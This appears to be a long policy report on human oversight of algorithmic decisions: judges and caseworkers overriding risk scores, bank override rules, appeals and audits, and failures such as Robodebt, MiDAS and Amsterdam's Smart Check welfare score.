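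### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

The most encouraging study concerns the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since August 2016, child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most reports of possible abuse or neglect, and they decide whether to send an investigator. If the model gives a child a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

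For a time, a technical fault fed the model wrong data, often zeros in place of real records, which made some scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been for 11,802 reports and compared them with what staff did.

Staff caught many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations of reports scored too low led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations. Staff were worse at catching false alarms. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation by mistake, compared with 66% of all the reports it marked.

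De-Arteaga and colleagues measured errors against the score the model should have given. Their results therefore show that people can notice when a model has bad data, but are weaker evidence of whether people can tell when a model with good data is wrong. Faults that give a model bad data are still a realistic danger, and no ethics board would let researchers create one on purpose.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

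Judges have done less well, though people disagree about what counts as doing well. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for an alternative punishment were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, but they followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of jail.

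Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change. The score did not reduce the total number of nonviolent offenders behind bars, and they found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they received higher risk scores, but judges have long been lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the chance of jail for young offenders would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it actually rose by 4. In the final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. A judge who spares a 19-year-old because he seems less to blame has not misjudged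 the risk, so Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier researchers, including Kleinberg and colleagues, overestimated how many mistakes judges make.

That defence is weaker for bail in the large mid-Atlantic city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), where judges must by law consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

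A judge might do this simply because they prefer to release more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved if released. Some of those 80 had been in jail, so Angelova and colleagues, like Kleinberg and colleagues, relied on the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges.

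On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by flipping a coin to decide when to override it. The researchers found similar results for defendants of different ages, so leniency towards the young does not explain the judges' poor record.

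*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first randomised field trial of a pretrial risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation before choosing between cash bail and release on a signature. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed an interim sample of 1,891 cases. Seeing the recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, but did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong.

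The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. This is compatible with the bail study because the two compared different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which tests how well the algorithm ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues took the recommendations as they stood, so an algorithm that ranks defendants better than a judge can still do worse on their test if its threshold is too strict.

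Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's. Current models are far more capable and might do better, but any model that receives only a few facts about age, charges and criminal record will lack whatever else the judge learns in the courtroom.

### The average across experiments

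Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

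*AutoAnalysis* (2026) gives an updated estimate that is more negative, at −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. AI agents found the studies, extracted the results and combined them under a plan registered in advance, with very little human involvement. If results follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 means that the better of the person and the system, working alone, would beat the combination about 60% of the time.

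The better of the person and the AI is a demanding standard, since a deployer often does not know in advance which will perform better. A combination can also perform worse than the AI alone but better than the person alone, which would still benefit a hospital that would not let software treat patients by itself. But the pattern matches the override condition, which becomes harder to meet as the system improves.

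### Why some people override well

The clearest difference is in what people know that the system does not. Allegheny's staff had heard the phone call and could open the original records, which showed the correct history even when the model was receiving zeros. In the bail study, good and bad judges used the information the algorithm also had in much the same way, but the good judges gained from other facts. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the bad judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

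Extra information can also mislead. After a bail judge in the weaker group heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, that judge released fewer other defendants for some time, with no gain in accuracy. The stronger judges did not react this way.

Judges' incentives also affect how they use recommendations. Many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A recommendation can change this by giving the judge something else to share the blame. Albright used a natural experiment in which some bail cases came with a recommendation and others did not, and found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), a second study by Angelova and colleagues,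 found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then went back to normal soon after the vote, with little change in misconduct.

Loan officers have a similar problem. When a borrower defaults, the officer is blamed for overriding the score but not for following it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system while working arrangements penalise that person.

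Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, they follow bad advice despite evidence against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on systems more when tasks were complex or time was short, and less when they had to answer to others. Some people have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, and stop following a system's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

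Experience may also have mattered in Allegheny County, where staff had learned to judge reports before the tool existed and so knew how to read the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would notice the same errors. Meyer reports, however, that decision support tends to help experts only slightly, and that less knowledgeable users with support can do worse than full automation.

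Workload limits how carefully officers can review the system's recommendations. The bank's officers spend four minutes on each of 10,000 files, or about 667 hours a year. If the system recommends refusing 2,000 applicants and the officers review only those, they can spend 20 minutes on each file in the same total time, enough to read it properly and phone the applicant. The bank would then approve the other 8,000 automatically, which would let some bad loans through and might bring those decisions under the rules on solely automated decisions. This would still be a much better use of the officers' time for applicants who face refusal.

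### Setting up the power to override

The studies suggest that a bank should tie the right to override to the reason for it.

| Ground | Example | Who may override |
|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | The file contains someone else's default | Any officer |
| The case is outside the use limit | A nurse with 14 months of credit history | Any officer, who must decide without the score |
| The system lacks a relevant fact | The applicant missed a payment while in hospital | An officer with a good record of such decisions |
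| The bank has an aim besides repayment | Helping customers after a flood | The head of credit, for all such customers at once |
| Anything else | Unknown in advance | Two officers who agree and write down why |

The upper rows don't include cases where an officer merely weighs the same facts differently from the model, because people seem to add least in those cases. The last row is there because no list of grounds will cover everything. The head of credit decides how to respond to the flood because otherwise a customer's chances would depend on which officer felt generous, as a young offender's did in Virginia.

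It is difficult to tell which officers are skilled at overriding the system and which are lucky. Suppose an officer overrides 40 refusals of applicants who each have a 23% predicted chance of default. If the officer chose them at random, about nine would default. Four defaults would look impressive, but about 3% of officers choosing at random would do at least as well. In a bank with 50 officers, one or two would have such a record by luck. When an officer refuses an applicant the system would have approved, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid.

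Officers could record a provisional decision before they see the score. Green counts this among the more promising ways to improve how people use algorithms, and it also gives the bank evidence of what the score changed. The log should then show the recommendation, the final decision, the reason and the time spent. If an override takes a written paragraph and a supervisor's signature while agreement takes one click, tired officers will accept the recommendation. The bank can reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements. It should keep the log for the length of the loan, because the six-month minimum that the European Commission's *Article 26* sets for a system's automatic logs would expire before most defaults.

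The override rate can then show when to investigate. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, an officer who overrides 1% of them catches at most a tenth of the errors. In 1,000 files, at most 100 overrides can be right, so an officer who makes more than 200 must be spoiling more decisions than they fix. Rates below 1% or above 20% should therefore prompt an inquiry. These limits assume that both kinds of error are equally harmful, so the bank would need separate limits for approvals and refusals. A high rate may also mean that officers are rightly overriding a system that is wrong more often than the provider claimed.

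Override rates between those limits reveal very little. Suppose two officers each override 85 of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which were wrong. An officer who fixes 40 errors and spoils 45 good recommendations leaves 105 errors, while one who fixes 67 and spoils 18 leaves 51. To tell them apart, the bank can add invented files with known errors to the queue and count how many each officer catches. It should also investigate sudden changes in these rates, large gaps between officers with similar files, and gaps between groups of applicants. In the Virginia courts where the score had most influence, judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

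The bank should not turn any of these rates into a target. Under some European guidance, near-constant agreement with the system is a sign that a decision is really automated, so a manager might demand that officers override 5% of files. If an officer met that quota by picking files at random, the overrides would fix 5 errors and create 45 in every 1,000 files.

### Override without a gain in accuracy

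Many people would keep the power to override even if it made decisions no more accurate. One reason is respect, since an applicant who explains a missed payment to someone able to act on it has been heard, whatever the decision. The European Commission originally made a similar argument for letting people take part in decisions about them. Another reason is that accuracy concerns only the outcome the system predicts, and the Virginia judges had a different aim, which many people share.

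These are good reasons, but they don't justify every override. A four-minute check by someone who never speaks to the applicant doesn't give the applicant a hearing. Leniency towards young offenders is a policy, and a legislature could write it into the recommendations so that all of them benefit equally. The harm caused by overrides also varies. Five extra errors in 1,000 small loans may be acceptable, whereas the overrides in the bail study led to about 24 more missed court dates or new arrests per 1,000 people released. Anyone who thinks that harm is justified should be able to say what the public gains from the overrides.

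Accountability is harder to assess. Green objects that override tends to make the operator a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame in place of those who bought the system. A deployer can partly address this by making a senior manager accountable for the override arrangements, including how much time officers get, and by promising not to punish officers for reasonable overrides that turn out badly.

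The strongest reason to keep a person involved may be to guard against rare, large failures. A system's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform on the day a database starts returning zeros. The power to stop the whole system, which Article 14 also requires, helps more in such a failure than thousands of separate overrides, but someone has to notice the failure first. In Allegheny County, staff were investigating around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, although they investigated very few of the reports whose correct scores were that low. Each of them was correcting one report at a time, and a manager who had counted those corrections each month might have found the fault sooner.

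## Reviewing decisions after they are made

One way to review decisions after they are made is to count corrections across many files, which might have exposed Allegheny County's faulty scores sooner. Other reviews begin with one person's complaint, an inspector's questions or a lawsuit. Each kind of review is good at finding different errors.

### What each kind of review can find

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because of a default that belongs to someone else with the same name. An appeal is the best way to discover the error, because the applicant knows the default isn't theirs. But the applicant can't tell whether the bank has mixed up other people's records too.

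| Review | Who starts it | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | The affected person | Wrong facts, overlooked circumstances | Patterns across cases, errors in the person's favour |
| Bulk audit | The deployer or an outside auditor | Unequal treatment of groups, drift, faulty data | Facts that never reached the file |
| Regulator's investigation | The regulator, often after complaints | Gaps between what an organisation says and what it does | Systems that nobody has reported |
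| Judicial review | Someone challenging a public body in court | Unlawful purposes, procedures or uses of power | Wrong decisions that an official reached lawfully |

Bias usually becomes visible only across many decisions. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, Lord Sales of the UK Supreme Court points out that an opaque system may have to produce a substantial number of decisions before anyone can see a pattern. Suppose a bank refuses 30% of applicants from one district and 20% from another. With 50 applicants from each, that is 15 refusals against 10, which could easily be chance. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation when there are 1,000 applicants from each district and the refusals are 300 against 200.

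A regulator can check what an organisation says about its system against the organisation's records. *Meaningful human involvement*, published by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reports that most employers the ICO examined thought they were using recruitment tools for decision support. The evidence indicated that the tools were in practice making solely automated decisions. A rejected candidate could not have discovered this, and the employers seem not to have noticed it.

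According to Sales, a court conducting judicial review usually considers whether the public body followed a fair procedure, stayed within its legal powers and reached a conclusion that a reasonable decision-maker could reach, rather than whether the decision was right. The court normally hears no oral evidence and does not order disclosure of documents. It relies instead on the public body's duty of candour, which requires the body to explain the relevant facts fully.

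This procedure suits disputes about law better than disputes about software. A claimant may need the code and an expert to interpret it, and the court may have to restrict who sees commercially sensitive material. Sales also raises the unsettled question of whether a claimant must prove that the entire system is flawed. If so, few people could afford to bring a case. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) lists other routes, including tribunals, ombudsmen and internal reviews, which are usually cheaper.

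### What a reviewer needs on record

Reviewing a decision depends on records made earlier. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a process reviewable if its records let an outsider assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. They took the idea from English administrative law, under which a judge can ask which facts an official considered without knowing how the official's brain works. A reviewer can likewise ask which data a model received without understanding its mathematics.

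Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. For the bank's credit score, the records might include:

- **Commissioning:** why the bank wanted a score, what it replaced, the impact assessment and the supplier's contract.
- **Model building:** where the 10,000 old loans came from, how the provider treated missing values, which models it tried and how it tested them.
- **Decision-making:** the data, model version, score and threshold for each application, what the officer saw and did, and what happened to the applicant afterwards.
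- **Investigation:** each audit, its findings, any repairs, and what the bank disclosed to whom.

The third item takes the most discipline because it has to record what actually happened, not what the manual prescribes. Under the manual, the officer should have decided the application from the nurse with 14 months of credit history without a score. A reviewer would need a copy of the screen, or at least a log of what it displayed, to learn that the officer had seen "23%, refuse". The log also needs to include the model version, because if the bank updates its model in March, it will need the old one to reproduce a February score.

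People often fail to keep such records because they don't realize anyone will want them, which Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. Recording everything is also a mistake. A reviewer may find less in four million unindexed log entries than in forty well-chosen documents, and a complete record of people's debts and illnesses is dangerous if it leaks. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to review them. They also concede that records achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them.

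Reasons that an official writes after a decision are a poor substitute for reasons given at the time. English courts are wary of later reasons, because even an honest official may shape them to answer the challenge. Sales thinks courts could be somewhat more flexible with automated systems, which may struggle to give reasons immediately, but should still scrutinise late reasons closely when the responsible official cannot explain the result.

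### Explanation and contestability

A good record helps the applicant only if they can use it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examined 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation that had proposed contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, as a principle for AI. The respondents disagreed about what contestability meant but agreed that its purpose was to protect individuals. Many thought contestability required the same processes used to challenge human decisions.

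Lyons and colleagues distinguish contestability from recourse, which in computer science means being able to change a model's output by changing one's own circumstances. The bank's formula shows the difference. An applicant with one missed payment who spends half their income on debt scores 23%, above the 14% threshold. The bank could offer two explanations:

- If debt took 20% of your income instead of 50%, you would score about 14% and be on the borderline.
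- If you had no missed payment, you would score 12% and we would approve the loan.

Telling a refused applicant how to qualify next time is advice about recourse, and it assumes that the refusal was correct. If applicants are told which missed payment led to the refusal, they have something to dispute, perhaps because the payment was someone else's or was due during a stay in hospital. To contest the decision, they also need a way to object and a person who can act on the objection. Some researchers would also involve affected people in designing the system, so that fewer of them have to complain later.

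In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer failed an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, since hardly anyone could understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain, as the bank's two explanations do, how far different data would have changed the result.

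The credit agency had also argued that the information was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information for this reason must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interest in secrecy against the interest in disclosure.

This right comes from the GDPR and covers solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a person decides on the basis of a system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right to an explanation does not include a right to a new decision. It covers most Annex III uses, so it should start to matter in practice when the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

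Colorado's law gives people who receive an adverse outcome certain rights to correct their data and to have a person review the decision. The right to review can apply even if a person made the original decision. How much the review helps will depend on what the reviewer reads, because a reviewer who sees the same information and the same recommendation to refuse will probably confirm the refusal.

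Since February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection law has given people the right to receive information about significant decisions made about them solely by automated means, give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if that person relied heavily on a system's recommendation.

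### The official's duty to inquire

An older rule may fill part of this gap for decisions by UK public bodies. It requires decision-makers to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock applied this test in the *Tameside* case of 1976. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, although its predecessor had agreed to replace them. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to help, and ordered it to go ahead with the old plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. He knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without their help.

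Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies the duty of reasonable inquiry to AI recommendations. Huq argues that when a system materially influences a decision, the official must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is needed depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output.

A visa official has to decide whether a visitor will leave on time. The Home Office used a tool that gave visa applications risk ratings, but dropped it in 2020 after campaigners brought a legal challenge. An official who saw a high rating might have asked the applicant for more bank statements and thought the file complete. Huq's argument implies that the authority should also have known what the rating predicted and whether it was reliable for applicants like this one. An official with thirty files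 a day can't test a model, so the department would have to do that once and give its staff the results.

The duty is less demanding than it sounds because, as Huq explains, later cases leave it mainly to the public body to decide what to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision when the official relies on the system.

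A court could adopt Huq's approach now, without inventing a new test. The approach would probably catch an authority that had asked nothing about its software. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's advice to councils, similarly warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from. But an authority that had read a glossy validation summary from the supplier might well satisfy the court, even if the summary concerned a different population. Craig's doubt seems justified for decisions as serious as detention or the removal of a child.

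The duty could also support bulk audits. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers whether the duty can be used against public bodies that fail to collect systemic information. A council that never recorded which groups its system flagged would struggle to show that it had informed itself about bias.

### Why appeals undercount errors

Many organisations treat a low number of successful appeals as evidence that their decisions are sound. The arithmetic does not support this. If a share *a* of people with an adverse decision appeal, and a share *s* of those appeals succeed, the share of adverse decisions that the appeals correct is

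corrected = a × s

Appeals may correct only a small share of denials, as in Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that older and disabled Americans can choose in place of the government's own insurance. These plans often require approval before treatment. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reported in 2026 that they had wholly or partly denied about 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the plans wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. Multiplying these two rates gives the share of all denials corrected on appeal, which is 9.3%, or about 380,000.

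Neither the success rate of appeals nor the share of all denials corrected on appeal is the error rate. If every denial that nobody appealed was right, 9.3% of all denials deserved reversal, and if every one of them was wrong, 97.8% did. Appeals data alone cannot narrow that range. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If the unappealed denials deserved reversal half as often as the appealed ones, about 1.5 million patients went without a correction they should have had.

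These figures cover every denial, whether or not software was involved. Some reversals happened because a doctor sent in a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable given the evidence the plan had.

According to Lyons and colleagues, some people do not appeal because of the cost, a lack of time or ignorance of their rights, or because agencies fail to tell them about a decision or how to challenge it. They also describe a survey of 519 social media users about content moderation, of whom 230 had appealed, and many complained that they had found no instructions or received no answer.

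An auditor can better estimate the number of bad refusals by reviewing a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed. Suppose the bank refuses 2,000 applicants a year, 60 appeal and 30 succeed. An auditor reviews a random sample of 200 refusals and finds that 20 rested on wrong data or broke the bank's use limit. That suggests about 200 bad refusals a year, of which appeals corrected 30. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be from about 120 to 300, but even 120 is four times the number corrected on appeal.

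### Outcomes that nobody sees

An auditor reviewing a bank's loan decisions can tell whether the bank followed its own rules, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, because only people who got a loan can repay it or default. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this difficulty, in which the decision itself determines whose outcome anyone observes.

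Reviewing only approved loans makes an over-strict system look good. If a bank approves 8,000 of 10,000 applications and 5% of those loans default, its managers can study all 400 bad loans, but they can't see which of the 2,000 refused applicants would have repaid. The next version of the model has the same gap because it is trained only on approved loans. If the current model wrongly rates self-employed people as risky, the bank will refuse them, and the new data won't include the repayments that could correct the mistake.

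The bank could check its scores by approving a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse. If the score is right, each loan to an applicant who scores 23% loses €610 on average, so approving 200 of them would cost the bank about €122,000. It would learn their true default rate to within about six percentage points, enough to distinguish 23% from the break-even rate of 14%. Smaller test loans would cut the cost. Defaulting also hurts borrowers, so the bank should leave out applicants with very high scores.

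Courts can't release dangerous defendants at random to see what happens. Comparing strict and lenient bail judges provides some of the missing evidence, but only about defendants whom some judge released. Nobody knows what would happen if courts released the defendants whom every judge jails.

### Robodebt, the Dutch childcare scandal and MiDAS

In three government systems, errors persisted long after the people affected had noticed them. The first, which Australians called Robodebt, used a simple calculation. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

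For example, a person might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Their income for the year would have been A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation made it look as though they had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight without work and had hidden it. The government demanded repayment unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

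The Dutch tax authority used a risk score to choose which childcare benefit applications to check, and for a time the score took account of whether the applicant was Dutch. The score only selected applications for checking. Much of the damage came from officials' harsh reading of the law, under which a parent who could not document a small part of the costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit.

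Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, compared claims with employers' records and could accuse people of fraud without human review. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many claimants no longer used and treated a failure to respond as a reason to find fraud. The penalty was up to four times the amount in dispute, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
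|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Benefit recipients, advocates, tribunal members | Parents, a lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament | Claimants and their lawyers |
| Early warning | Tribunal rulings from March 2017 | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | Lawsuits in 2015 |
| When the practice ended | November 2019 | The top administrative court dropped the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019 | Automatic fraud findings stopped in 2015 |
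| People affected | About 433,000 | About 30,000 parents on early estimates, later more | About 40,000 |
| Money | A$751 million collected unlawfully, then two settlements that added A$112 million and A$475 million in compensation | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim, billions of euros in all | About $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement, approved in 2024 |

In Australia, individual appeals worked for the people who brought them. Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not challenge such rulings in court, and the tribunal did not publish them, so other recipients could not rely on them. The government continued the practice for another 32 months, until it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned of the problem before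 the scheme began.

The Dutch parents were less successful in court because judges accepted the authority's reading of the law for years. The data protection regulator investigated and established in 2020 that the authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, which no parent could have shown from a single file.

MiDAS also shows that light human involvement can leave thousands of people wrongly accused. When Michigan reviewed its fraud findings, it found that 85% of those the software had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of those in which staff had taken some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure what the staff contributed.

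### Changing the use limit

When an appeal succeeds, the deployer should look for similar decisions. Suppose 20 of the bank's 60 appeals concern payments that borrowers had paused under a government scheme, and 18 succeed. The bank can search its records for every refusal with a paused payment, which may take an afternoon, and reopen them all without waiting for the applicants to complain. It also has to change the limit, or it will refuse more applicants for the same reason next month.

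| Finding | Change to the limit | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The score counts paused payments as missed | Narrow it: no score for files with a paused payment | Reopen every such refusal |
| The credit bureau has sent zeros since Tuesday | Suspend use until test files score correctly | Rescore everyone since Tuesday |
| Test loans show that refused applicants repay as often as approved ones | Withdraw the score | Invite refused applicants to apply again |

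The bank should narrow the system's use when it can identify the group for whom the system fails. If it knows that something is wrong but not whom it affects, it should suspend the system, then investigate. It should withdraw a system that fails at its purpose, or whose purpose turns out to be unlawful, as Robodebt's did.

A small cluster of complaints, such as four successful appeals from one town, could be chance and may only justify reading more files. The bank should still decide beforehand what result would trigger a suspension of the system and who can order it. Someone in internal audit with no stake in the purchase is a better choice than the manager who bought the system or a minister who has promised savings, since both have a reason to delay by asking for another month of data. Whoever has the authority is unlikely to use it unless the bank has kept enough trained officers to make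 decisions without the system's scores.

A suspension should end when the system passes a specified test. If it ends on a fixed date, the bank may simply wait.

### When review comes too late

One objection to reviewing decisions after they are made is that the harm has already happened, and a refund does not restore a lost home. The Dutch authority fined Uber in 2026 over incidents that began in 2018. Green makes a similar objection to human intervention after an automated decision.

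In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights stressed that AI can cause harm very quickly and on a huge scale. Robodebt is an example, since at its height it sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as officials had previously sent in a year. The committee also found that people often do not know that AI has affected them, and that gaps between regulators leave some of them with no redress.

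In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that AI endangers the right to an effective remedy. It blamed a lack of transparency and of effective ways to challenge decisions. British regulators also have no power to test systems before release or to block dangerous ones. The committee wants prior approval for high-risk systems and a single AI regulator to take complaints, monitor harm and punish wrongdoing. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, that regulator would be able to take systems off the market.

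A new regulator would need money as well as powers. At least 13 UK regulators already have some responsibility for AI, and in February 2026 they told the committee that legal powers alone would not be enough (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). The government's reply to the report was due by 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 17 November.

The committee makes a strong case for prior approval, but decisions still need review afterwards. The Epic sepsis model looked good in its developer's tests, and only outside studies of its use in hospitals exposed the problem. A test of the bank's score before the pandemic would not have included the payments paused during it. Pi and Proctor argue in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* that preventive rules need effective redress alongside them, and these cases support that view.

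Review can also take place before the harm is complete. A government that suspects an overpayment can hold off collecting until someone has checked the file and the person has had time to answer. On a debt of A$2,000, waiting 60 days costs the state about A$16 in interest at 5% a year. If Australia had done this, wrong letters would still have frightened people, but the government would not have taken their money. A bank could also wait before demanding early repayment, as could a company before closing a driver's account for poor reviews. Sepsis alerts and reports of a child in danger can't be delayed in this way, because waiting is itself a decision and can do more harm than acting.

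## A worked example: a score for checking welfare applications

A city that checks welfare applications can usually ask for a missing document before it pays anyone, so it has more time than a nurse responding to a sepsis alert. Amsterdam spent years preparing a score called Smart Check and followed most of the advice on responsible AI, but abandoned it after one pilot.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

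When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to an investigator, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint article by MIT Technology Review, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

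The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial review of applications. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

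The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, and chose a type of model that lets staff see which inputs raised a score.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, when an application was flagged, one employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the decision. Staff also had training and instructions to counter automation bias. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

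In March 2022, the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, told the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists the council's three objections: inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory, the city was processing too much personal data to find a few irregularities, and it was using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control. The council said only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

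The city removed age and some other inputs and carried on. This dealt with much of the first objection, but changing the inputs could not resolve whether the city should score every applicant at all. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

### Bias tests and the pilot

To test for bias, the city had to choose between measures that gave conflicting results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model.

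| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. In a trial on recent applications, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

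To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This removed most of the gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports later found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

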